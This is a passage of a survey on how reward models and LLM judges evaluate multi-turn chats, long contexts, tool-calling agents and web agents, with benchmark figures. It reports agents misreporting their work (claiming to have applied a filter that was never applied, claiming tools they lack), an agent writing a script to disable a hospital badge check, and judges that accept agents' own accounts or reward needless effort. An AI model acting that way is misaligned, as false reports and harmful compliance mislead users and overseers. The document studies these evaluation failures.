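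With ties excluded, the scalar reward model ArmoRM-8B agreed with the people on 76.4% of pairs, GPT-4o on 78.2%, DeepSeek-R1 on 80.7%, and the team's own model, MTDEval, on 81.9%. If each conversation appears in only one pair, there are at most 300 pairs and the margin of error is about 5 points, so the ranking of these four judges is uncertain.

MTDEval adds a small scoring network to ArmoRM and trains it on about 11,000 pairs of conversations, with verdicts from five LLM judges. Because the judges often disagree, the training also estimates each judge's probability of choosing conversation A when A is better, and of choosing B when B is better. More reliable judges then have more influence on what the network learns. MTDEval's 5.5-point lead over ArmoRM suggests that training on whole conversations helps, although the sample is too small to be sure.

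The results from InterMT are much less encouraging. Its dialogues mix text and images. For example, the assistant may draw a vase and then restyle it at the user's request. Annotators compared single replies on four criteria, including image quality and consistency with earlier turns. They compared whole conversations on five, including helpfulness and consistency of style.

Chen and colleagues prompted five models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to make the same comparisons. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% to 53.7% on single replies and 51.7% to 54.9% on whole conversations, so they did little better than guessing on either. Asking the models for reasons made almost no difference.

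The researchers nevertheless conclude that models judge single turns better than whole conversations. They base this on a separate task in which the models gave scores from 0 to 3. The average correlation with human scores was between 0.18 and 0.24 for single turns, and between 0.09 and 0.19 for whole conversations. Both correlations are weak, and there is no such difference in the pairwise results.

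The gap between InterMT and the everyday conversations may come more from the questions than from the judges. Choosing the better conversation overall is often easier than deciding which has the more consistent style, especially when ties aren't allowed. Noisy labels probably don't explain the whole gap, since Chen and colleagues report that a judge trained on InterMT data agrees with people about 75% of the time.

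### Training on more turns

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training a judge on these dialogues. Their prefix model learns from pairs of replies that share the same history. Their chain model learns from pairs of whole conversations that share only the opening question. Both use the Bradley-Terry loss, and the only difference is what counts as an output:

- **Prefix model:** the probability that reply A beats reply B, given everything said before.
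- **Chain model:** the probability that conversation A beats conversation B, given the opening question.

The prefix model matched human preferences better, possibly because a pair of replies gives a clearer training signal. If one conversation is better at turn 2 and worse at turn 5, a single label for the whole conversation doesn't indicate which turn mattered.

The team also trained judges on only the first few turns of each conversation and tested them on later turns. Judges trained on more turns judged the next turns more accurately, but the benefit faded for turns further ahead. The amount of data and computing was the same however many turns a judge trained on, so the improvement did not come from more training. A developer whose users have 20-turn conversations therefore has reason to be wary of a judge trained only on the first three turns, though the experiment doesn't show where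 accuracy would become unacceptable.

### Pairs that differ over several turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, tried to fill the gap in ordinary preference data without paying annotators. Their method generates pairs of conversations in which the assistant does worse at every turn of the rejected version:

1. Take an existing conversation and cut it off after a randomly chosen turn.
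2. Continue it twice, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns.
3. In the chosen version, have the assistant answer each user message normally.
4. In the rejected version, have the assistant invent a related but different request at each turn and answer that one instead.

The invented request does not appear in the finished conversation. If the user asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe, the rejected version might contain an excellent recipe for vegetarian moussaka. Many rejected answers in RewardBench's Chat Hard section have the same kind of fault.

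These pairs do not directly teach a reward model to catch the mistake in the Lisbon example. The sunset reply answers the user's latest question but conflicts with something she said earlier. A typical rejected reply in MUSIC fails to answer the latest question, so a reward model can detect the fault from that turn alone. The simulated user also responds to each version separately, so a reward model could learn to recognise a user who keeps repeating a request. That would be useful in real chats, but it is not the same as checking the assistant's answers.

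Li and colleagues trained two scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for the same number of steps. The baseline used about 73,000 Skywork pairs, and the other model used the same pairs plus about 31,000 from MUSIC. They didn't train a third model with 31,000 additional pairs that differed only in the last reply, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of multi-turn contrasts from the benefit of more varied data written by Gemini.

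The team tested each reward model by using it to guide a chatbot through three-turn conversations. At every turn, the chatbot wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies and the reward model selected one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred those guided by the MUSIC model for both sets of opening prompts, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations guided by either reward model also did much better than those produced without best-of-N sampling.

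Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the extra training data, played the user and chose the winner, so the MUSIC model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. No person judged the conversations. The reward model also only had to select the last reply, three times over, and never had to rank two complete conversations. The test therefore shows whether better reply selection leads to conversations that Gemini prefers.

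The results on RewardBench do not depend on Gemini's verdicts:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

The added data did not harm single-turn judging. Only the 3.9-point gain in Reasoning is clearly larger than sampling error, and Li and colleagues did not expect it. They suggest that training on coherent dialogues may help the model follow reasoning steps. If the model had simply learned to spot answers to the wrong question, Chat Hard should have gained the most, but it gained only 1.3 points.

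### Many turns or a long text?

A conversation with many turns can be short. MUSIC's training conversations have at most 2,048 tokens, while a user can paste a 50,000-token contract into a single message. A reward model might struggle with the contract because of its length, and with a ten-turn chat because the user keeps changing what they want.

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length with Long-RewardBench. Each item has a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more answers. The contexts come from tasks such as answering questions about documents, summarising and writing code. The team labelled the answers by scoring each one with an automatic measure suited to the task. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, so a judge can lose points for preferring an accurate summary that is worded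 differently.

The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent by context length, with each judge's RewardBench score for comparison.

| Judge | RewardBench | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 89.0 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
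| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Nemotron 70B | 84.6 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.9 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues' full results on context length are mixed. Several judges are still above 50% accuracy at 8,000 tokens, and the two best at 128,000 tokens do far better there than at 4,000. Their statement that the accuracy of strong reward models falls below 50% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens comes from a preliminary test of four judges on two tasks.

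Longer text probably does not make judging easier. The items differ at each length, so the longest ones may have answers that are easier to tell apart. For the same reason, the falling scores of other judges do not isolate the effect of length.

Scores far below 50% probably result more from unreadable verdicts, as with LLaVA-Critic, than from bad choices. With long inputs, many judges stopped following the required output format, and some gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. Gemma 2 scored zero because its context window holds only about 8,000 tokens.

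Training can fix much of this. Tang and colleagues first had a strong model judge the answers using only the relevant passages, where its verdict was more reliable. They then added back the passages they had left out and trained smaller judges to reach the same verdict on the full text. After this and a further stage that rewarded consistent explanations, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across the six lengths rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, but its RewardBench score fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

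Padded contexts differ from real conversations because the padding doesn't change the right answer. The judge learns to find a few relevant passages and ignore the rest. In a conversation, a later message can change the meaning of an earlier one. If the woman in Lisbon says in her fifth message that her father will stay at the hotel that evening, the terrace with the steps may be a good recommendation. A judge that finds only the message about the wheelchair would reject it. Long-RewardBench is unlikely to test whether a judge can follow such changes either, because its tasks, such as answering questions about documents and writing code, are not conversations.

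None of these studies measures how much accuracy a reward model loses when it makes the same judgement over many turns instead of one, and possibly no published test does. TurnWise tests the models that answer, not their judges. Tests of tool-calling agents, however, do report accuracy by length and number of turns.

A matched test would keep the two replies and the label the same but give the judge either the full Lisbon conversation or a single message asking for a sunset viewpoint that a wheelchair user can reach. Padding the single message with irrelevant text until it is as long as the conversation would show whether any drop in accuracy comes from length or from having to piece the request together across turns.

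## Judging agents that call tools

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments, such as the date and the two airports for a flight. A mistake may not show in the reply to the user, so a reward model also has to read the calls and their results.

LLM judges choose the correct one of two single tool calls more than 80% of the time. In a 2026 test where judges compared two whole runs, the best judge averaged 70%, and some judges that did well on one kind of task did no better than guessing on another. The two tests are not matched, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder a whole run is to judge.

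Five test suites for tool calling differ in how much of a run the reward model has to judge. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tests it on single calls, and *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests it on single replies at some point in a run. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has it compare two possible next steps, while *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has it label every step. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has it compare whole runs. Agents that browse websites or operate a desktop have separate test suites.

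| Suite | What is judged | Size | Source of labels | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | One call | 1,500 pairs | Answer key | LLM judges above 80%, best scalar models higher | Calls made when no tool can help |
| TRBench | One reply in context | 2,983 pairs | Answer key and automatic checks | Best 71.9% | Multi-turn tasks |
| ToolPRMBench | One next step | 984 pairs | Reference runs and LLMs | Many open models no higher than about 55% | Unfamiliar data |
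| AgentProcessBench | Every step | 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs | People | Three LLMs match 67% to 72% of labels | Too many steps passed as correct |
| Plan-RewardBench | Whole run | 1,171 pairs | Panel of LLM judges | Best average 70.0% | Outdated plans and needless effort |

### One tool call

Each item in FC-RewardBench contains a user's request, a list of available tools, a correct call and a wrong call. Agarwal and colleagues took the requests and correct calls from the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used tool-calling test. They collected the wrong calls from 25 models. In one pair, the correct call sets the number of players to 6 and the wrong call sets it to 5. Wrong values like this account for 650 of the 1,500 pairs, wrong function names for 403, and the wrong number of calls for 245.

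All six LLM judges scored above 80%. Scalar models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard were less consistent and mostly scored lower. The team trained its own scalar models, also called ToolRM, on 180,000 pairs of correct and wrong calls, and the two largest had the highest scores of all.

Part of that lead may come from ToolRM having trained on mistakes by many of the same models. About 73% of the wrong calls in the suite come from models that also produced wrong calls for ToolRM's training data, though in response to different requests. Very weak models also made many of the mistakes, with one 0.5-billion-parameter model responsible for 687 of the 1,500 wrong calls. Li and colleagues think strong reward models can detect these wrong calls too easily, which is partly why they built TRBench.

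Scores on FC-RewardBench predict how useful a reward model is for best-of-N sampling. Agarwal and colleagues had 11 reward models each choose the best of 32 outputs from six tool-calling models on five benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's FC-RewardBench score and the accuracy of its choices averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on which model wrote the outputs.

Success on single calls is a weaker guide to multi-turn tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn section, selection with the largest ToolRM raised the accuracy of all five Qwen3 agents tested, in one case from 10.3% to 14.1%. But it lowered the accuracy of all four agents from the xLAM-2 family, which specialises in tool calls. The largest drop was from 67.0% to 61.6%.

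### One reply in context

TRBench adds multi-turn tasks and takes its wrong replies from seven strong models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best general-purpose judge, at 64.2% overall. It scored between 55% and 91% on the eight groups of single-turn tasks but only 41% on the multi-turn group. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a much smaller scalar model, scored 71.2% overall and 61.2% on the multi-turn group.

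This does not show that the scalar model is better. Li and colleagues gave an LLM judge credit only if it was right in both orders, the same rule that lowered GPT-4o's scores on long chats. Half credit for conflicting verdicts would put Claude's accuracy between 64% and 82% overall and between 41% and 71% on multi-turn tasks, depending on how many of its errors were conflicts. The scalar model's scores fall within both ranges.

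The highest overall score, 71.9%, belongs to a 4-billion-parameter LLM judge that the team trained on 30,000 pairs of replies. To decide which reply in a pair was better, the team compared the calls in each reply with the correct ones. Two calls to the same tool get a similarity score:

similarity = arguments with matching values / distinct arguments in either call

Suppose the correct call searches for a flight from Oslo to Rome on 3 May for two passengers. A call with only the number of passengers wrong matches three of the four arguments and scores 0.75. If it also adds a seat preference that the correct call doesn't have, three of the five distinct arguments match and the score falls to 0.60. A call to the wrong tool scores zero. The reply's score is the average over all the correct calls, but a reply with the wrong number of calls, or with two identical calls, scores zero.

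The rule needs no human labels beyond the answer key, but it treats an equally good alternative as an error. A judge trained to predict the rule's scores learned how they were distributed and did badly on new kinds of task. Training on comparisons between two replies worked better.

That training raised the 4B judge's accuracy on TRBench by 14.3 points. The paper's later published version, *ToolRM* (2026), reports gains of up to 17.9 points. It has the same main title as the work on FC-RewardBench. But when the judge was used to choose among 16 outputs on ACEBench, another tool-calling test, training improved the accuracy of the chosen outputs by only 1.3 points.

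### Each step of a run

ToolPRMBench gives the reward model the run so far and two possible next actions. For some pairs, Li and colleagues followed a known correct run and had a model propose a different action at one step. For others, they let an agent attempt the whole task, kept the failed runs, and had an LLM find the first wrong step and write a correction.

An action that differs from the reference may still be good, so GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku voted on every pair. The team kept pairs with unanimous support, dropped those with none, and had people check some of the rest. In a random sample of 100 LLM-verified pairs, people agreed with 96 of the labels.

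Commercial LLM judges were the strongest group overall, but the comparison favours them. Two of these judges, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, had also voted on the labels, and the filter based on those votes removed many pairs that they would have got wrong. Many open language models, and reward models trained on mathematics or web navigation, struggled to score above 55%.

The team trained a 4B judge with reinforcement learning, partly on data from the same suite. It did better than the commercial judges on average and also improved on unfamiliar data. Two versions trained to imitate examples lost accuracy on the unfamiliar data, by 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms. A developer who trains a judge on one set of tools should therefore test it on others before relying on it.

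In AgentProcessBench, the judge scores each step instead of comparing pairs. A step gets +1 if the agent made progress, 0 if it did something reasonable with little effect and −1 if it made an error. Opening a valid web address that returns an error page gets a 0, because the agent couldn't have known that it would fail. Repeating a failed action without changing anything gets a −1. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets a −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

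Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767). They could see labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet while they worked, but these matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. That is not much better than calling every step correct, which would match about 63% by a rough count from the published statistics. Fan and colleagues found that LLM judges in general are biased towards positive labels and have trouble telling harmless exploration from error.

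Even good step labels can give a misleading picture of an agent. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents in the suite, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it had made many mistakes. Averaging step scores can favour agents that give up, so it is worth checking for this.

### How Plan-RewardBench works

Each of the 1,171 pairs in Plan-RewardBench consists of two complete runs at the same task with the same tools. The judge reads the tool descriptions, the user's messages, every call and every result, and then picks the better run. The pairs belong to four families:

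- Complex planning (484 pairs) tests whether the agent completes every part of a request and adapts when the user changes it.
- Error recovery (361) begins with a tool that fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to find the cause and try something different.
- Irrelevant or unavailable tools (275) contains requests that the agent should answer directly, or for which it should admit that it lacks the right tool.
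- Safety refusal (51) tests whether the agent refuses harmful requests promptly without refusing harmless ones.

The tasks come from Toucan, a collection of agent runs with real tool descriptions and recorded results. Wang and colleagues had several models attempt each task, and about 70% of the runs in the suite are unedited. Most of the others are good runs made worse by small edits to what the agent tells the user, with the tool calls and results unchanged. For example, an edited run might recommend a hotel that fits the user's first budget but not the lower one they gave later. The remaining 8% contain errors inserted by a program, such as a needless tool call.

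A panel of LLM judges labeled the runs by giving each one three scores from 1 to 5, with separate criteria for each family. A run got a 1 if it attributed a fact to a tool that never returned it. The team used the median score, and when scores differed widely, a further LLM review settled the disagreement or discarded the run. The team then paired higher-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, had an LLM compare the two, and kept only the pairs where its verdict agreed with the scores.

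The paper lists only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 for all these stages, so the final comparison is not a fully independent check. If both models overlook a kind of mistake, it will probably be missing from the labels too. Discarding ambiguous cases may also have made the suite easier than real work, where a judge has to decide about every run.

Two people independently judged which run was better in 291 of the pairs, including the entire safety set. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86 on safety, 0.81 on irrelevant tools, 0.75 on recovery and 0.71 on planning. This is good evidence that most pairs have a recognisable better run, but it doesn't show how often the LLM panel picked it.

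The better run in a pair can still be bad. In one task, a parent asks whether to leave early for a child's soccer practice because of a storm, and the agent's only tools search for wallpapers. In both runs, the agent falsely claims to have other tools that could check the weather. The rejected run is worse because the agent also asks which weather website the parent prefers, as if it could open one. A judge that passes or fails single runs should fail both, but accuracy on these pairs doesn't indicate whether it would.

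### Accuracy on whole runs

The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for eight of the 21 models in the study. Wang and colleagues showed each pair to the LLM judges in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50% for every model.

| Model | Multi-turn planning, easy | Multi-turn planning, hard | Single-turn planning, easy | Single-turn planning, hard | Recovery | Safety | Irrelevant tools | Average |
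|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.4 | 68.8 | 84.6 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3 | 61.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 66.8 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 70.3 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.4 | 47.5 | 81.1 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.0 | 45.8 | 83.9 | 62.2 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
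| Qwen3-30B | 72.0 | 64.7 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 40.7 | 57.8 | 66.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 70.6 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| QRM 27B (scalar) | 58.9 | 49.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 | 49.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 52.8 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average, but GPT-5 was far better on safety, Gemini 3 Flash was best on irrelevant tools, and the 8B scalar model was best on recovery. Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models can use explicit signals such as error messages but lack the reasoning that planning requires. INF-ORM only partly fits this explanation, since it came close to the best judges on planning. Size alone doesn't explain its success, because the 27B scalar model did little better than guessing.

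The ranking by average is mostly uncertain. Each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the top 11 models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, are within 3 points of each other. The average also gives the 51 safety pairs the same weight as the 361 recovery pairs. If every pair counted equally, Qwen-Plus would still lead with about 71%.

Qwen-Plus also produced some of the runs in the suite. The team used separate models to produce and label the runs, but did not exclude the models that produced them from being tested as judges. A judge might favour its own style, but this would not necessarily raise its score, because models like Qwen-Plus produced both chosen and rejected runs.

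A further experiment suggests that the averages help predict how well a reward model chooses among an agent's attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-32B attempt each task in the newer BFCL v4 four times, and had several reward models each choose one attempt. Choosing at random gave 49.3% accuracy, and always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5%. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1%, about half of the possible gain, and the Skywork scalar model reached 52.1%. A small Llama judge that had scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench reached 49.4%, no better than random choice.

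### Which low scores could be guessing

With only 51 safety pairs, any score between 36% and 64% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Qwen-Plus, Qwen3-30B and all six scalar models in the study score within that range. Wang and colleagues accurately describe the scalar models as clustering around chance on safety, but the sample is too small to show that they are guessing. INF-ORM's true accuracy, for example, could be from 45% to 72%.

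GPT-5's score of 84.8% on safety is clearly better than guessing. Its lead over other judges is less certain. GPT-5.1 helped write the labels, and two models from the same company may tend to agree on which refusals are proper and which are excessive.

The hard multi-turn planning set has only 73 pairs and a margin of error of about 11 points, so GPT-5's 45.8% does not show that it is worse than chance. But its 23-point gap behind Qwen-Plus is too large to be sampling error alone, and is good evidence that GPT-5 judges these runs less accurately. Gemini 3 Flash has a similar weakness. Related models from OpenAI and Google labelled the pairs, so a bias in the labels towards those companies' judgement can't explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did poorly.

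A developer who needs to judge both safety and planning could reasonably use a separate judge for each. But that choice should be based on a larger test than Plan-RewardBench, with newer models. The test should also include runs in the users' own language, because all the runs in Plan-RewardBench are in English.

### Four mistakes in judging runs

Wang and colleagues read through the judges' errors and describe four recurring mistakes. Their analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

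Judges miss when a constraint is outdated. If a user asks for hotels under $200 and later lowers the limit to $120, a weak judge may prefer a run that searches well with the $200 limit. The calls succeeded and the answer matches their results, but the user no longer wants that answer. A judge has to read the two messages together to see the problem, as with the wheelchair user in Lisbon.

Judges give credit for needless tool calls. When a direct answer would do, they often prefer the run that called a tool first.

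Judges also give credit for blind retries, in which an agent repeats a failed call without changing it. In one pair, the user wants a picture of a page layout. The rejected run goes like this:

1. The agent creates a canvas and sends a badly formatted request for a blue rectangle, which the tool rejects.
2. It asks for the finished picture. The tool returns a heading but no image data.
3. It corrects the first request, and the tool draws the rectangle.
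4. It asks for the picture again with the same call and gets the same heading.
5. It repeats the identical call a third time, with the same result.
6. It tells the user that the canvas exists but the image data is incomplete.

In step 3, the agent recovered by finding the cause of the error and fixing it. In step 5, it retried blindly and never used another available tool that returns the picture's pixel data. A judge that considers only whether the agent kept trying may give both steps equal credit.

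The pair also shows that such labels can be debatable. The preferred run fixes its own drawing error and ends by presenting the picture to the user, but the paper's shortened version of that run shows no image data either. If the run never received any, the rejected run was more honest, and a judge that preferred it for that reason would be marked wrong.

The fourth mistake is to excuse a late safety violation because the earlier turns went well. In one pair, the agent first gives useful technical help in a long exchange about a hospital's computer systems. The user then asks for a script to disable a security check that requires a supervisor's badge on the hospital's kiosks. The agent refuses in the chosen run and suggests asking the incident team for an emergency exception, while in the rejected run it writes the script. Under the safety criteria, a run is scored by its worst moment, so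 the earlier help should not raise the score, but judges often let it outweigh the violation.

On safety tasks, judges also tended to prefer a refusal that blames missing tools over one that gives the real reason. An agent that says it has no tool to disable a badge check sounds open about its limits, but it implies that it would help if it had one.

### The bias towards visible effort

Needless calls and blind retries both add activity to the record of a run, and judges appear to treat this as a sign of quality. Wang and colleagues call the preference for needless calls an "effort bias" and suggest that judges have learned to associate more tool use with more help.

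The errors of ToolRM's largest model are separate evidence for this bias. Agarwal and colleagues had it choose among 32 outputs from Qwen3-1.7B on BFCL's single-turn tasks, and compared the results with Qwen3-1.7B's single most likely output. Total errors fell from 742 to 573, and wrong argument values fell by 28%, but errors on requests that no available tool could satisfy rose from 185 to 210. They conclude that ToolRM tends to favour making a call even when none is appropriate.

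ToolRM's training data may be one reason. Only 10,000 of its 180,000 examples cover requests that the agent cannot answer with the tools and information it has. In nearly all the others, the right response includes a tool call, so the model has few examples from which to learn that making no call can be correct.

Some developers discourage extra calls with a fixed rule. In *Tool-R0* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, the reward shrinks when the agent makes more calls than the reference answer contains. The rule used to score the TRBench judges' training data gives zero to any reply with the wrong number of calls. Both rules require a known correct answer, but a judge is most useful on open-ended tasks that don't have one.

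How serious the bias looks also depends on how heavily the criteria penalize inefficiency. In one planning pair, the agent adds 5, 10 and 15, uses the total in an equation, and later repeats the addition. Its final answer is correct, and it loses to the other run only because of the repeated sum. Some users would never notice the repetition, and a judge that ignores it arguably applies a different standard. AgentProcessBench would normally count such a redundant step as neutral. A needless call matters much more if it costs money, takes a long time or changes something outside the conversation.

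A cleaner test would add one irrelevant call to a correct run, leave the answer unchanged, and measure how often the judge prefers the longer version. This would separate a preference for effort from a failure to detect other faults.

### Long runs

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens of input and drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges fall below chance. They suggest that LLM judges lose the most accuracy because they read both runs at once, which doubles the input length.

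The result for the longest inputs is based on few pairs of runs. No run in the suite exceeds 29,622 tokens, even with the tool descriptions, so an input can pass 32,000 only by combining two long runs. Runs in the longest category average about 6,500 tokens. With so few pairs, scores below 50% could easily arise by chance. They could also come from judges that failed to give a readable verdict, as happened with long documents in Long-RewardBench.

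Accuracy by number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | LLM judges | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 |

LLM judges were more accurate on runs of more than 30 turns than on the shortest ones, while scalar models were close to guessing on the longest. This doesn't show that extra turns help LLM judges, because most of the shortest runs come from the family with irrelevant tools, which is difficult for other reasons, and the longest come mainly from planning and recovery. Still, the table suggests that developers with very long runs should be more wary of scalar models than of LLM judges, at least while both runs being compared fit comfortably in the judge's context window.

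A judge may receive less than the full run. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how judges check tool-call arguments, notes that software for running agents often shortens the record to save space. One tool in OpenAI's Agents SDK cuts results longer than 500 characters unless they come from the last two turns, and Anthropic's guidance for long-running agents includes clearing old tool results. A judge that reads the shortened record can't check claims against the missing results. A developer who shortens the record for the agent should keep a full copy for the judge.

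## Judging agents that browse the web

A web agent reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms to do something for a user, such as buying a product or looking up a travel time. A judge usually marks each run on its own as a pass or a fail, so most tests of these judges report precision and recall.

When the best LLM judges of early 2025 passed a run, they were right about 70% of the time. On a sample of the same runs, judges from 2026 were right 77% to 89% of the time when they passed a run, but they rejected many more of the successful runs. Many web benchmarks instead score agents with hand-written rules, which rarely pass a failed run but reject almost half of the successful ones.

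### How AgentRewardBench works

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 runs by four agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3 70B. The agents attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks:

- WebArena (100 tasks) uses private copies of ordinary websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map.
- VisualWebArena (100) has tasks that depend on images. Llama 3.3 skipped these because it reads only text.
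- AssistantBench (33) sends the agent to the live web to answer a question.
- WorkArena (18) has basic tasks in ServiceNow, a software platform for offices.
- WorkArena++ (100) combines such tasks into longer ones.

Six experts who research web agents labelled every run for whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects (such as buying extra products), and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second expert relabelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of them. This check covered at most 100 runs by one agent on one benchmark, so agreement on the longer office tasks could differ.

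Lù and colleagues tested the judges on 1,106 of the runs. Their published percentages imply that 295 of these (27%) succeeded, so a judge that passed runs at random would have a precision of 27%.

### What the judge sees

The standard judge in the study receives the user's goal and a list of the agent's steps, each with the web address, the action and the agent's stated reasoning. It also receives the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and fields. It doesn't get the earlier pages, so it has to rely on the agent's account of them.

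The team also tested two earlier judges. AER is given the agent's reasoning and actions, plus either a screenshot of the final page or a written caption of it. NNetNav is given a summary of how the page changed at each step. It rates the run from 1 to 5 and passes it if the rating is 4 or above.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o, page tree | 69.8 | 83.1 |
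| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, page tree | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| AER, caption | 67.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page tree | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, page tree | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| NNetNav | 52.5 | 82.4 |

No LLM judge reached 70% precision overall, so if any of them had been used to select runs for a training set, more than 30% of the selected runs would have been failures.

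The overall figure combines very different results from individual benchmarks. GPT-4o's precision was 95% on WorkArena's basic tasks but only 63% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. The ranking of the best judges is uncertain, because GPT-4o's precision has a margin of error of about 5 points.

### Judges pass too many runs and rules pass too few

GPT-4o and the rules made almost the same number of mistakes, 156 and 162, according to counts derived from the percentages. By those counts, GPT-4o passed 351 runs, of which 106 were failures, and rejected 50 successful runs. The rules passed 197 runs, of which 32 were failures, and rejected 130 successful ones. Which is better depends on whether a false pass or a false rejection does more harm.

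Rules reject good runs because the people who write them can't anticipate every acceptable answer. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park". A rule can also go out of date. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks who runs a company, where the stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints a new chief executive.

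The rules work better on some tasks than others. On WorkArena, they passed 92% of the successful runs and no failed ones. On AssistantBench, they passed only about four runs, three of which had failed.

These errors distort the success rates that benchmarks publish for agents. The table compares the share of runs that the experts, the GPT-4o judge with the page tree, and the rules each counted as successful.

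| Agent | Overall: experts | Overall: judge | Overall: rules | WebArena: experts | WebArena: judge | WebArena: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 20.4 | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate 9 points above Qwen2.5-VL's, both overall and on WebArena, but Qwen2.5-VL scores higher under the rules in both cases. Lù and colleagues treat this as a weakness of rules, but their judge also ranks Qwen2.5-VL higher on WebArena, because it overstates that agent's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only 8. A developer comparing agents therefore needs to check the judge's errors for each agent separately.

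### Believing the agent's own account

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four kinds. They don't report how common each one is.

An agent can misread the page, and a judge that hasn't seen the page may repeat the error. In one task, the user asks for the product in the second row and second column of a shop's listing. The agent opens the second product in the first row, but writes in its reasoning that this is the right one. The judge accepts the claim and marks the run as successful.

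An agent can also claim a success that never happened. In one office task, the agent has to filter a list by an ID. After several failed attempts, it states that it has applied the filter, although the list is still unfiltered. The judge writes that the agent applied the filter and passes the run.

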